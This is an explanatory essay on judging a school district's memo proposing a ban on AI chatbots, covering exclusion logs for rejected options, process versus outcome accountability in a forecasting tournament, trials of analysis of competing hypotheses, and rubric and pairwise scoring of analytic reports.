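The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects and of the alternatives. From 1978, regulations by the White House's Council on Environmental Quality also required agencies to explain briefly why they had eliminated any alternatives from detailed study. An agency that ruled out a railway in favor of a highway, for example, had to give its reason publicly, and opponents could challenge it in court.

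The legal basis is now weaker. The Council withdrew its regulations in 2025, so agencies now rely on their own procedures. The Act, as Congress amended it in 2023, calls for a reasonable range of feasible alternatives but doesn't expressly require an agency to explain why it dropped an alternative. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how they conduct these reviews, including how they identify feasible alternatives.

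HM Treasury's *Green Book* sets out how British officials should appraise spending and policy. In the 2022 edition, they first build a long list of options by varying the scope of the policy, the kind of solution, who delivers it, how quickly, and who pays. They test these options against a few critical success factors, such as affordability and whether the organisation could carry the option out. The options that pass form a short list, which must include carrying on as usual and doing the minimum necessary. Officials do a full analysis of costs and benefits only for the short list.

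This makes the first cut the most important one to check. Officials may spend months comparing four shortlisted options, but that analysis won't recover a fifth that somebody ruled out in an afternoon.

A long list of options for the school district could vary three things. The ban could end at grade 5, 8 or 12. It could cover all AI tools, only open chatbots, or only unsupervised use. It could start everywhere at once or in a few schools. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations, of which the memo recommends one. The adviser doesn't need to explain the other 17 separately, because one reason can rule out a whole group. For example, if the filter can't work in some schools and not others, all nine staggered versions are ruled out. Because nine rejections then depend on that one claim, someone should call the vendor to check it.

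### Hypotheses and calculations that never reach the page

An adviser also leaves out explanations. In the memo, the adviser blames chatbots for students' lack of writing practice, but phones, absences or a change in homework policy could also be responsible. Readers will trust the memo more if the adviser lists these alternatives and gives the evidence against each. Intelligence analysts do this formally in a method called analysis of competing hypotheses.

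An analyst can leave out calculations in the same way. Suppose bans have no effect on test scores, and an analyst compares districts in 20 independent ways, with a 5% significance threshold. The chance that at least one comparison looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the analyst reports only that one, the reader sees a convincing result and can't know about the other 19.

Analysts who aren't hunting for a result also make choices that readers never see. In *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) measured how much such choices can matter by giving 73 teams the same survey data and asking them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Of the teams' more than 1,200 estimates, about 25% showed a significant reduction in support, 17% a significant increase,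 and 58% no clear effect. A reader who saw only one team's paper could have come away with any of these three answers.

These percentages make the disagreement look larger than it was. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele pointed out in a 2023 reply that the estimates were consistently small, so most teams agreed that immigration had little effect. But a policy memo often depends on whether an effect exists at all, and the teams were split on that question.

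Breznau and colleagues also recorded every analytical decision they could identify, but those decisions explained less than 5% of the variation in results. They found that researchers' prior beliefs barely predicted the results either, although a later reanalysis by George Borjas and Breznau found that teams favouring immigration tended to report more positive effects. A reader therefore can't tell from a list of choices how each one changed the result. An analyst can help more by running the calculation under the main alternatives and reporting the full range of results.

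### An exclusion log for the memo

Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reports that the 52 causal studies in the Stanford SCALE review, which the memo cites, came from a pool of 1,686 papers. By relying on the review, the adviser also relied on the reviewers' decision to set aside the other 1,634 papers (97%). The log should include that decision along with the adviser's own exclusions.

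| What I left out | Why | What would bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Option: ban through grade 5 only | I thought the rule would change partway through middle school. Wrong, since middle school starts at grade 6. | Reopened 20 Nov |
| Option: ban through grade 12 | Two principals say teachers already set work that needs a chatbot | A staff survey showing that few do |
| Option: allow only tutors that withhold answers | The district has no licence for one | A price from a vendor |
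| Evidence: 1,634 papers in the Stanford review | They can't test cause and effect. I relied on the review's sorting. | A question that needs no causal study |
| Evidence: 5 of the 9 studies I read in full (named in the appendix) | Three had no comparison group, two tested university students | A good argument that the university results apply to children |
| Hypothesis: phones, not chatbots, are why students write less | Students went on writing less after we restricted phones | School figures that show otherwise |
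| Analysis: reading scores in two neighbouring districts, before and after their bans | One rose and one fell. Too few to tell. | Results from more districts |

The superintendent can act on several of these entries the same day. The reason for leaving out the tutors concerns what the district owns, not whether they would help. That omission is harder to defend given the Stanford review, which found that students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

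The reason recorded for leaving out the 1,634 papers is sound only when the question is whether chatbots lower test scores, because a survey can't show that. But the memo also predicts how many teachers will enforce the ban and whether students will use chatbots at home, and surveys or interviews among those papers may be the best evidence on both.

Many advisers would leave out the last entry, since the comparison produced no conclusion. The board should still see it, because the memo describes what neighbouring districts have done and a reader could easily assume that their bans had worked.

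### How exclusion lists go wrong

The most common weakness is a vague reason, such as "not relevant" or "not practical". The third column helps to expose vague reasons, because an adviser who gives one will struggle to say what would bring the item back.

Some evidence suggests that reasons for leaving something out are more reliable when they take little interpretation. Nama, Hennawy and colleagues (2021), in *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening*, studied reviews in which two people had screened every abstract. In the first ten, letting one screener reject abstracts alone would have lost 8.6% of the studies that belonged in the review. None of these losses came from rejections for reasons such as the wrong age group, research on animals, or a document that was only a conference abstract. Screeners made more mistakes when the reason concerned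 the treatment or the outcome, which are harder to judge. This may be partly because they used those reasons so often, since Nama and colleagues measured losses as a share of all eligible studies, not per rejection. Screeners who gave two or more reasons for a rejection were also seldom wrong. If the superintendent has time to check only two entries in the log, they should be ones that rest on a single judgment, such as "too few to tell".

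Reviewers can also come up with reasons after deciding what to exclude. A reviewer who has already seen the results can write a rule that removes the unwelcome studies, and the finished list will still look orderly. Fixing the rules before the search guards against this, but few reviewers can show that they did so. Only 2 of the 14 pharmacy reviews stated that their methods were set in advance and justified any departures from them. De Santis and colleagues add that some teams register a protocol shortly before submitting the finished review, which is weak evidence that the rules came first. Before opening the first study, the adviser could email the superintendent's office a few lines on what will count as good evidence.

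A reason for leaving something out may be honest when someone records it but later stop being true. Rosen's team excluded one paper because it was a follow-up to a trial they planned to include. They later dropped the trial for lack of data, but nobody reconsidered the follow-up. Rosen and Suhami say the follow-up would have been excluded on other grounds, but the team hadn't checked. Whenever the adviser changes the recommendation, it's worth rereading the log for reasons that depended on the old recommendation.

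A list can also be too long to use. If the adviser logs all 64 results of the first database search, a board member is unlikely to reach the line about grade 5. The adviser can follow PRISMA here too, by giving counts for most of the exclusions, listing the near misses by name with reasons, and covering in the main text the few that someone is likely to contest. For this memo, those are probably the grade 5 cut-off and the tutors.

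The hardest failure to spot is a list of rejected options that no one would seriously have chosen. An adviser who wants a ban through grade 8 can set it between "do nothing" and "confiscate every device", give excellent reasons for rejecting both, and appear to have considered the alternatives. The superintendent can ask whether any similar district has chosen one of the rejected options, or whether anyone on the board would argue for it. If neither is true, a serious alternative is probably missing. It also helps to let an option's supporters describe it. A librarian who already teaches sixth-graders to question a chatbot's answers would write a much stronger version of "supervised use in middle school" than an adviser who has decided against it.

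## How well good process predicts good results

The process record and the exclusion log help the superintendent judge how the adviser worked, but neither shows whether a ban would help students. They are useful for judging the memo only if careful methods tend to lead to better conclusions. Researchers can test that only on questions whose answers eventually became known. Those tests found a connection in some cases, but it was weaker than one might expect.

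The research compares holding people accountable for how they reached a judgment (*process accountability*) with holding them accountable only for whether it proved right (*outcome accountability*). Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) set out the usual arguments for each in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*. Supporters of process accountability think it unfair and wasteful to judge people on results they can't control, since that rewards luck. Supporters of outcome accountability reply that employees will follow approved procedures just for show and use them as an excuse when things go wrong.

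### A ten-month forecasting tournament

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared the two systems in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 volunteers could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. They gave probabilities, wrote justifications, and could revise both until the answer was known.

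All the volunteers first took a 90-minute course in good forecasting practices, such as looking up how often similar events had happened, updating forecasts as news arrived, and reviewing past mistakes. The researchers then randomly assigned the volunteers to three groups. They told the outcome group that only accuracy would count, and the process group that only the quality of their forecasting process would count. In the hybrid group, accuracy and process each counted for half.

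The process score ran from 0 to 100 and had two equal parts. For one part, the researchers searched three years of earlier tournament data for the habits that best predicted accuracy and chose four: how often a person forecast each question, how many links their justifications contained, how many news stories they opened on the tournament's website, and how many substantial comments they wrote. Forecasters knew roughly how the researchers had built this part, but not which habits it included.

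The other part came from peers, who were trained forecasters not competing with the volunteers. They read the justifications with the writer's identity and probability removed, and rated each from 1 to 5 for how much it helped their own forecasting and how insightfully it applied the course. An average of about 11 people rated each justification, and the researchers adjusted for harsh and lenient raters.

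Few organisations could build a process score this good, because few have three years of scored results to base it on. Even so, the process group made the least accurate forecasts. The table shows the Brier score (a measure of squared error, where lower is better) of each group's average forecast, and how often peers changed their own forecasts after reading a justification.

| What counted | Brier score | Readings that changed a forecast |
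|---|---|---|
| Process only | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Both equally | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcome only | 0.277 | 8.2% |

Chang and colleagues add up the squared errors for every possible answer, so a forecast on a yes-or-no question scores twice what it would under the method used for the adviser's forecasts. On their scale, someone who always answered 50% would score 0.5.

The process group's score was 19% worse than the outcome group's. The difference was smaller between individuals than between group averages, and it appeared on only one of two measures of accuracy. Individuals in the hybrid group did about as well as those in the outcome group. Individuals in the process and outcome groups were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season. The process group fell behind on later questions, as one would expect if the outcome group was learning from its results.

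Process accountability did help people share what they knew. Peers who read a justification changed their forecast 10.6% of the time if the writer was in the process group and 8.2% of the time if the writer was in the outcome group. About 85% of all changes made the reader more accurate. The average improvement per change was similar for all three groups, so the process group helped readers more because its justifications changed forecasts more often.

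A fourth group, which was not held accountable and received no feedback, scored 0.411. Comparing it with the other three groups gives only weak evidence that any accountability is better than none, because the researchers did not randomly assign its members from the same pool. They recruited this group through press coverage, set fewer entry requirements, used a separate platform, and gave it no training. The lack of training probably explains little of the difference, because outcome-accountable forecasters who had not been trained scored 0.269, about the same as those who had. But the fourth group's members may have been less skilled or less committed.

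### Habits that predict accuracy without causing it

Forecasters who reported using the course's guidelines more often were more accurate, and the relationship was equally strong in all three groups. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use the guidelines, was the least accurate.

One possible explanation is that the habits were mainly a sign of other traits. People may open many news stories and revise often because they are curious and quick to notice change. Paying people to open stories gets more stories opened, but it doesn't make anyone more curious. Similarly, if a superintendent noticed that the best advisers cite the most studies and began to reward citations, the next memos would cite more studies, and the number of citations would no longer distinguish good advisers from bad ones.

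Chang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they had expected the result for a different reason. They thought people held accountable for their process would stick to standard practice, while people held accountable for results would keep trying new approaches until one worked. How often each group received feedback may also have mattered. The process group received its scores once a month, while the outcome group received one whenever a question resolved, about three times a month. Both groups could see how the questions had turned out.

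The researchers had only one chance to design each system, and they accept that better guidelines or more detailed feedback might have helped the process group. The tournament also suited learning from outcomes unusually well, because it had more than 130 varied questions, all with clear answers. The researchers leave open whether the result would hold where people have fewer chances to learn.

If rewarding a habit makes it less informative, the superintendent should be careful about scoring the process record. Using the record to choose which studies to reread is safer, because advisers who know it will be used this way have little reason to pad it.

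### Laboratory experiments

Earlier laboratory studies mostly favoured process accountability. In a much-cited 1996 study, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found that people who expected to explain their reasoning gave better-calibrated probabilities in one experiment and were better at telling likely events from unlikely ones in another. But *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) points out that overall accuracy did not improve in either experiment, and that the participants also paid more attention to irrelevant information.

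Patil and colleagues identify two reasons why such experiments may make process accountability look better than it would be at work. Most participants didn't know what the evaluator considered a good procedure, so the safest course was to think carefully about every side. An adviser who knows that the superintendent likes a particular template can just fill it in. Participants in the process groups also usually expected an interview about their thinking, while many in the outcome groups were only offered money for correct answers. Expecting an interview may have made people feel that the researchers valued their views, which may have led them to try harder.

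The benefit of process accountability also depends on the type of task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people learned to estimate a quantity from several clues. In simple tasks, where each clue adds a fixed amount to the answer, people held accountable for their process made better judgments than people held accountable for outcomes. They had no such advantage in complex tasks, where the effect of one clue depends on the others.

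The difference is easiest to see in the formulas that Hoffmann and colleagues used in a similar pair of experiments. Participants estimated how poisonous imaginary bugs were from four features, such as the length of their legs and the number of spots on their backs. Each feature had a value from 0 to 5. In the simple task, the answer was

y = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄,

so one more point on the first feature always added 4. In the complex task, it was

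y = (4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ + 2x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄) / 8.5.

Under the complex rule, one more point on the first feature adds about 0.5 if the second and third features are both 0, but 6.4 if they are both 5. People can learn the simple rule by working out what each feature is worth, but they do better on the complex rule by remembering similar bugs.

Estimating the cost of the school district's filter is a simple task in this sense, because it means adding up licences, installation and staff time. Predicting the effect of the ban is complex, because strict enforcement may help students who have no chatbot at home and do nothing for those who do. Even the laboratory results that favour process accountability mostly concern questions like the cost estimate, which someone in the finance office could check directly.

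Hoffmann and colleagues found no benefit even in the simple task. Participants judged the same 25 bugs ten times each, for 250 practice estimates, and learned the right answer after every estimate. After 20 of these estimates, the justification group also had to explain their judgment well enough for another person to reproduce it. They had a better chance of winning a €50 voucher if that person came close. Everyone then judged new bugs without explanations or feedback. The typical error, on a scale from 0 to 50, was as follows.

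| Task | Had justified their judgments | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Complex (97 people) | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| Simple (110 people) | 6.2 | 5.8 |

These differences are too small to show that justification did harm. But for the simple task, the results were about 11 times as likely if justification had no effect as if it helped. The only clear effect was that people felt slightly less confident just after explaining themselves. Participants who gave fuller explanations were no more accurate than the rest, which is a reason not to trust a memo just because it explains its reasoning at length.

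This experiment has limits too. Twenty explanations may have been too few to change how people thought, and all the participants earned money for accuracy, so everyone was partly accountable for outcomes. Hoffmann and colleagues also suggest that the process groups in older studies may have done better because accountability for outcomes made the other groups do worse. Most of those studies compared the two kinds of accountability without including a group that had neither.

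That reading seems to conflict with the tournament, where outcome accountability worked best. Chang and colleagues note that nearly all the earlier experiments took place in a single session, which gave people little chance to learn from their results. Pressure to be right may become helpful only after people have answered many questions.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses, step by step

An organisation can also require analysts to follow a particular procedure. The best-studied example in policy work is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), devised by the CIA analyst Richards Heuer. It is meant to reduce *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a favoured explanation. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process" for avoiding common errors, and recommends it to analysts who want to keep a record of what they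 considered. American and British government handbooks recommend it too.

The procedure has eight steps. Suppose the adviser uses it to work out why the district's students are writing less.

1. List the possible explanations. The adviser lists chatbots, phones, and a new policy of setting less homework.
2. List the important evidence.
3. Draw a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. Working across each row, rate how well the evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (very inconsistent) to 2 (very consistent).
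4. Remove evidence that fits every explanation equally well. Complaints from parents about short essays would go at this point.
5. Add up only the negative ratings in each column. The explanation with the least negative total is the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion depends on one or two items.
7. Report how likely each explanation is, including the less likely ones.
8. Say what future evidence would change the conclusion.

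| Evidence | Chatbots | Phones | Less homework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students went on writing less after the district restricted phones | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Writing fell most among students who use chatbots most | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| The decline began a term before most students had tried a chatbot | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Teachers keep finding chatbot text in essays | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total of negative ratings** | **−2** | **−3** | **−1** |

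By this rule, the homework policy is the most likely cause. The sixth step shows that this conclusion depends on the date in the third row. If that date is wrong, chatbots have no negative ratings and become the leading explanation. For the eighth step, the adviser could say that writing should recover in any school that goes back to setting more homework.

The rule in step five is the weakest part of the method. Under this rule, the chatbot text in students' essays adds nothing to any total, even though it is evidence for the first explanation. If the adviser added up all the ratings, chatbots would lead with 3, against 1 for homework and −3 for phones. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) suspect in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists can disprove universal claims but never prove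 them. A single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but a single fact is unlikely to disprove a claim about why students in one district are writing less.

The totals also depend on how freely an analyst uses the strongest rating. Mandel and colleagues imagine analysts who agree that five items count mildly against explanation A and that three count more strongly against explanation B. All of them rate each of the five items −1, which gives A a total of −5. An analyst who rates each of the other three −2 gives B a total of −6 and prefers A. An analyst who saves −2 for extreme cases rates each of the three −1, which gives B a total of −3, and prefers B.

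### Testing the method

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. They randomly chose half to receive their scheduled ACH training before the test and told them to use the method. The others trained afterwards and could work however they liked.

The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a detained person belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the person, such as age and language, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. The researchers could calculate the correct probabilities from these numbers using Bayes' rule, treating the facts as independent. The probabilities for the four tribes were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

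| | ACH | Own approach |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
| Average sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between ratings of the facts' usefulness and their real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Neither group did well. An analyst who had ignored all 12 facts and given each tribe 25% would have been wrong by only 13.5 points on average. The difference in error between the groups could be due to chance, since each had only 25 members. But plausible values for the difference range from a 2-point advantage for ACH to an 11-point disadvantage, so ACH is unlikely to offer a large benefit on this task.

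The last row is more favourable to ACH. Analysts who used it were much better at recognising which facts were informative, probably because they had to compare each fact with every tribe, but they then failed to use that knowledge. In the other group, analysts who recognised the informative facts also gave more accurate probabilities, but in the ACH group there was almost no such connection. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the crude scoring rule caused this, though they had not predicted the result and want others to replicate it.

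*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the same analysts' written work. The trained analysts had not followed all the steps, and most counted supporting evidence despite the rule against it. Four-fifths of the untrained analysts had drawn up a similar table without being told to. The experiment therefore tested training people in ACH and telling them to use it, which is what intelligence agencies do. It can't show what would happen if analysts followed every step exactly. Evidence on whether the method reduced confirmation bias was mixed.

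A defender of ACH could object that real analysts rarely have exact percentages and a complete list of explanations. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, partly answered this objection by using vaguer evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, who were not professional analysts, whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. The evidence was background checks that made one answer "likely" or "highly likely" and reports from informants of varying reliability.

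The cases had no correct answers, so the researchers tested whether people's conclusions followed from their own beliefs. Suppose a participant says that "likely" means 75%, that a doubtful informant is right 55% of the time, and that an excellent one is right 95% of the time. The background check and the doubtful informant point to a street artist, and the excellent informant to a gang member. The odds that the suspect is a street artist should then be

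(0.75 / 0.25) × (0.55 / 0.45) × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.19,

which is a probability of about 16%. By that standard, people using ACH did no better than people using no method. Both groups kept their probabilities too close to 50%, and both gave the two possibilities a total of more than 100%. When the same evidence came back with the two answers swapped, the ACH group's probabilities shifted by 22 points on average when they should have stayed the same, compared with 18 for the others.

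Karvetski and Mandel describe two more experiments. In one, by Whitesmith, ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence. In the other, by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, people judged a case before and after using ACH. Their probabilities were less consistent afterwards, and the group's average was less accurate. The participants also tended to count two clues that always occurred together as two independent pieces of evidence. An adviser could make this mistake by giving separate rows to two news articles based on the same study.

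Later results are similar. Product on Purpose's online guide *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)* reports that Dhami and colleagues found in 2024 that the standard table did not reduce confirmation bias, but a table with explanations in rows and evidence in columns did. The guide also cites a 2025 experiment by Otzipka in which people who used ACH to judge a suspect's guilt became more confident but no more accurate. If that result holds up, the method could make a board more willing to act on advice that is no better than before.

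### Correcting and averaging the answers

Mandel and colleagues found two ways to make the analysts' estimates more accurate after the analysts had finished. The first was to make each person's probabilities add up to 100%. If an analyst gives four explanations 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, and the smallest possible correction takes 5 points from each. This correction cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Dividing each probability by the total, which is simpler, cut it to 13.

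When Yuan and colleagues made a similar correction to AI forecasts, accuracy improved by less than 3%. The human analysts had more to gain because their totals were so far from 100%.

The researchers then averaged the corrected probabilities of all 50 analysts, which reduced the error to 9 points, 61% below the original figure. Averaging just three analysts' answers was enough for most of that gain. Part of the gain arose because averaging pulls extreme answers towards the middle, and random numbers improved by a similar amount. But averaging also put the four tribes in a more accurate order, which it did not do for random numbers, so the analysts' answers must have contained some information.

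The superintendent could apply the same method to the adviser's explanations for the decline in writing. Suppose the adviser thinks there is a 60% chance that chatbots are the main cause, 30% for phones and 40% for homework. These add up to 130%, so subtracting 10 points from each gives corrected figures of 50%, 20% and 30%. The superintendent could then ask two other people for their own figures and average all three. This takes less time than a course in ACH and has better evidence behind it, although the estimate of how much it helps comes from one small experiment with one correct answer. It works only if the list includes every serious explanation. If the real cause is a change in how teachers mark essays, the corrected figures will be wrong even though they add up to 100%.

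### Following steps and giving usable reasons

A superintendent who hears that the adviser "used a structured method" has therefore learned little about whether the memo is right. The adviser may have skipped steps, as the trained analysts did, and the steps may not have helped even if the adviser followed them all.

Better evidence supports asking whether other people can use the adviser's reasoning. In the tournament, most readers who changed their forecasts after reading a justification became more accurate. The specialists who checked claims in AI-written reports improved when they could compare their own case with an AI agent's. In both cases, readers had something specific to compare with what they already knew.

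However, reasons that readers can use may still be wrong. In the tournament, the group whose justifications changed the most minds also made the least accurate forecasts. Its readers still benefited, perhaps because they combined its arguments with their own knowledge. A board member who knows nothing about chatbots is less able to do this and may adopt the adviser's mistakes.

On this view, ACH may be more useful for showing reasoning than for calculating an answer, so the adviser could keep the table and leave out the totals. A principal who reads the table can object that the decline began later than the third row claims, and can see that this would change the conclusion. A paragraph that called the homework policy "the most plausible cause" would give the principal nothing specific to dispute. Heuer's chapter recommends ACH partly for this purpose, which the trials did not test because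 they measured only the analysts' own judgments.

### When there are no outcomes to answer for

A board member might reasonably say that the finding that outcome accountability works better is irrelevant here. The outcome group did well because it received clear results on more than 130 questions in ten months. The district will get at most one late and ambiguous result from the ban, so an adviser held accountable for that result alone would have almost nothing to learn from.

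For most of the memo, then, the choice is between process accountability and none, and the evidence on that choice is limited. In the tournament, the process group scored 0.330 and the group without accountability scored 0.411, but the two groups came from different pools of people. Hoffmann and colleagues made a properly matched comparison and found no difference. The case for asking how the adviser worked rests more on helping other people find mistakes than on making the adviser more accurate.

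A hybrid of process and outcome measures is still possible, because parts of the memo have outcomes. In the tournament, the hybrid group closed 62% of the accuracy gap between the process and outcome groups and kept 71% of the process group's advantage in changing readers' minds. For the memo, the outcome measures could be the checked facts and sums and the forecasts that will resolve by spring, and the process measure could be how much the adviser's reasoning helps other people.

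The district can measure that help directly for any claim that will later prove true or false. Before the vote, the superintendent asks several principals how likely it is that at least 80% of teachers will report enforcing the ban in April. The principals then read the adviser's reasons, with the adviser's own probability removed, and answer again. Suppose one principal moves from 70% to 55%, and the survey shows that fewer than 80% of teachers enforced the ban. The principal's squared error has fallen from 0.49 to about 0.30, so the memo helped. One question proves very little, but if several principals answer five questions for each memo, the district will gradually learn whether the adviser's explanations tend to make people's forecasts more accurate.

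Chang and colleagues weighted the two halves equally only as a neutral starting point. They think the right balance depends on the task and on how reliably good process produces good results. They also cite research in which people with two competing goals concentrated on one and ignored the other. An adviser whose record depends on the April survey has a reason to spend the week phoning teachers about enforcement instead of reading about how children learn to write. The superintendent can counter this by keeping the scores separate, so that a good forecast about April does not make up for a weak argument about 2032.

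## Choosing criteria and a way to score

The superintendent now has a set of checked facts, some forecasts with dates attached, a record of the work and a list of what the adviser left out. Someone still has to judge whether the memo's argument is good enough to act on. People who judge work without an answer key mostly use one of two methods. With a *rubric*, they score the work against a list of criteria, each with a description of its levels. With *pairwise comparison*, they read two pieces of work and say which is better, without scoring either.

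A rubric gives a reason for each mark. If a principal gives a memo 1 out of 3 for evidence and 3 out of 3 for clarity, the adviser can see what to fix, which would not be clear from an overall score of 8 out of 10. But someone must decide in advance what quality consists of, and readers may then overlook anything that isn't in the rubric.

In pairwise comparison, a judge picks the better of two memos without needing a list of criteria. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone argued in 1927 that people can tell two things apart more reliably than they can put a value on one alone. But if the judge gives only a preference, the adviser doesn't learn what was wrong with the losing memo.

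### From comparisons to a ranking

Suppose the superintendent had asked three advisers the same question, and 15 teachers and principals compared the memos in pairs. Memo A beats memo B 10 times out of 15, and B beats C 10 times out of 15. The usual way to turn such results into a ranking is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each memo a strength, s, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

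A beat B twice as often as it lost, so A's strength is twice B's. B's strength is likewise twice C's, which makes the three strengths 4, 2 and 1. The model predicts that A should beat C with probability 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%, which is 12 times out of 15, even though nobody has compared the two. Readers therefore don't need to compare every pair, which saves work when there are many memos (ten memos make 45 pairs).

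Now suppose the readers do compare A with C, and A wins only 9 times. No set of strengths fits all three results exactly, so the best fit is the one that makes each memo's expected wins equal its actual wins (19 for A, 15 for B and 11 for C). The strengths become about 1.44, 1 and 0.69. A still comes first, but its weak result against C lowers its estimated chance of beating B from 67% to 59%.

These strengths are only relative. Strengths of 40, 20 and 10 would give the same predictions as 4, 2 and 1, so the model can't show whether even the best memo is good enough to use. A superintendent who has only one memo has no other memo to rank it against, but could compare it with an earlier one that the board found useful.

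### A rubric from American intelligence

One of the most developed rubrics for strategic advice comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. Congress called for standards in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The resulting directive, ICD 203, contains nine "tradecraft standards" in its current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). The table lists them under the short names used in Bishop's *Benchmarking Best Practices* (2024), with an example of how each might apply to the school memo.

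| Standard | What the analyst should do | Example for the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Describe how good the sources, data and methods are | Say that the main trial tested high school students |
| Uncertainty | State and explain doubts about the main judgments | Give the chance that teachers will enforce the ban, with reasons |
| Distinguishing | Separate information from assumptions and judgments | Label as an assumption that the filter must cover all 20,000 students |
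| Alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations and outcomes | Consider phones and homework policy as causes of weaker writing |
| Relevance | Address what the reader needs to know and what follows from it | Say what the board has to decide, and by when |
| Logic | Argue clearly, and mention evidence on both sides | Explain why results from older students support a ban through grade 8 |
| Consistency | Explain any change from earlier advice | Say why this advice differs from last year's memo on phones |
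| Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgment the information allows, without dodging hard ones | Commit to a recommendation |
| Visuals | Use charts or tables where they help | Put the costs in a table |

Some of the standards are very specific. Analysts must express uncertainty using fixed sets of words, in which "likely" means a probability of 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. The memo's 70% chance that home use will rise would therefore be "likely".

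Evaluators score a sample of finished reports each year. For most standards the levels are poor (0), fair (1), good (2) and excellent (3). According to Tim van Gelder, whose research group has studied the scale, the 26-page document that defines these levels is not public. But the directive describes what a good treatment of alternatives contains, and the superintendent could build four levels from that description:

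- **Poor (0):** the memo blames chatbots for students' weaker writing and mentions no other cause.
- **Fair (1):** it mentions phones and homework policy but doesn't assess them.
- **Good (2):** it weighs the evidence for each cause and states the assumptions involved.
- **Excellent (3):** it also says how likely each cause is, what each would mean for the ban, and what new evidence would change the answer.

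Adding up the scores can hide a serious fault. Accuracy has its own unnumbered levels, so the other eight standards give a maximum of 24 points. A report that scored zero for logic and full marks for everything else would still total 21. Multiplying the scores would reduce that total to zero, but would do the same to an excellent report without a chart. As van Gelder explains, an organisation can instead set rules, such as requiring at least "good" for logic whatever the total. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes a similar approach in the Defense Intelligence Agency's guidance for analysts, which divides the qualities of a report into critical, required and "when appropriate".

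### What critics and defenders of the standards say

*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) reviews critics' claims that the standards add little, because analysts followed most of them long before 2004 and because they are too commonsensical to guide anyone. The second reason is doubtful, since untrained postgraduates in the same study often disagreed about how to apply the standards.

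A more serious objection is that the scale can reward form over substance. In *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), 15 people with experience marking essays used eight of the standards to score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. One complained that the scale "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". Another pointed out that a report could be rated fair if it gave a probability without explaining it, but lost marks if its explanation was mistaken, so an analyst who noticed this would learn to explain less.

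It is also unclear whether following the standards makes analysis more accurate. Riehle reports that ODNI's evaluators don't grade accuracy, because it is so hard to determine. Their scores therefore can't show whether higher-rated reports are right more often. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* raises the possibility that constant warnings about overconfidence could do harm by making analysts underconfident, as the Canadian analysts' forecasts already were.

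The usual defence of the standards is more modest. Bishop writes that they raise "the collective floor, if not the shared ceiling", and that many critics accept this. This is plausible, because analysts who have to state their assumptions and name an alternative will find it harder to submit very careless work. Bishop also says that scores have improved steadily, but that is weak evidence of better analysis, because the evaluators use the same standards that analysts learn to write to. The standards also can't improve the work of analysts who don't know them. *Masters of Analytical Tradecraft* (Rojas, 2019) reports that none of 30 Air Force intelligence analysts who were informally asked had heard of the directive.

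### Testing a measure without an answer key

Since neither method can serve as a neutral test of the other, Yang and colleagues describe three indirect ways to validate a measure.

- **Check whether judges agree.** This is easy to measure, but it tests reliability, not validity.
- **Compare the judgments with an outside indicator.** Researchers in mathematics education have compared pairwise judgments with ordinary exam marks. Legal briefs and policy memos usually lack a suitable indicator.
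- **Build in differences in quality.** Researchers produce better and worse versions of the same work and see whether the method puts them in the right order. This shows only that the method can detect the differences they created, which may not resemble those in real work.

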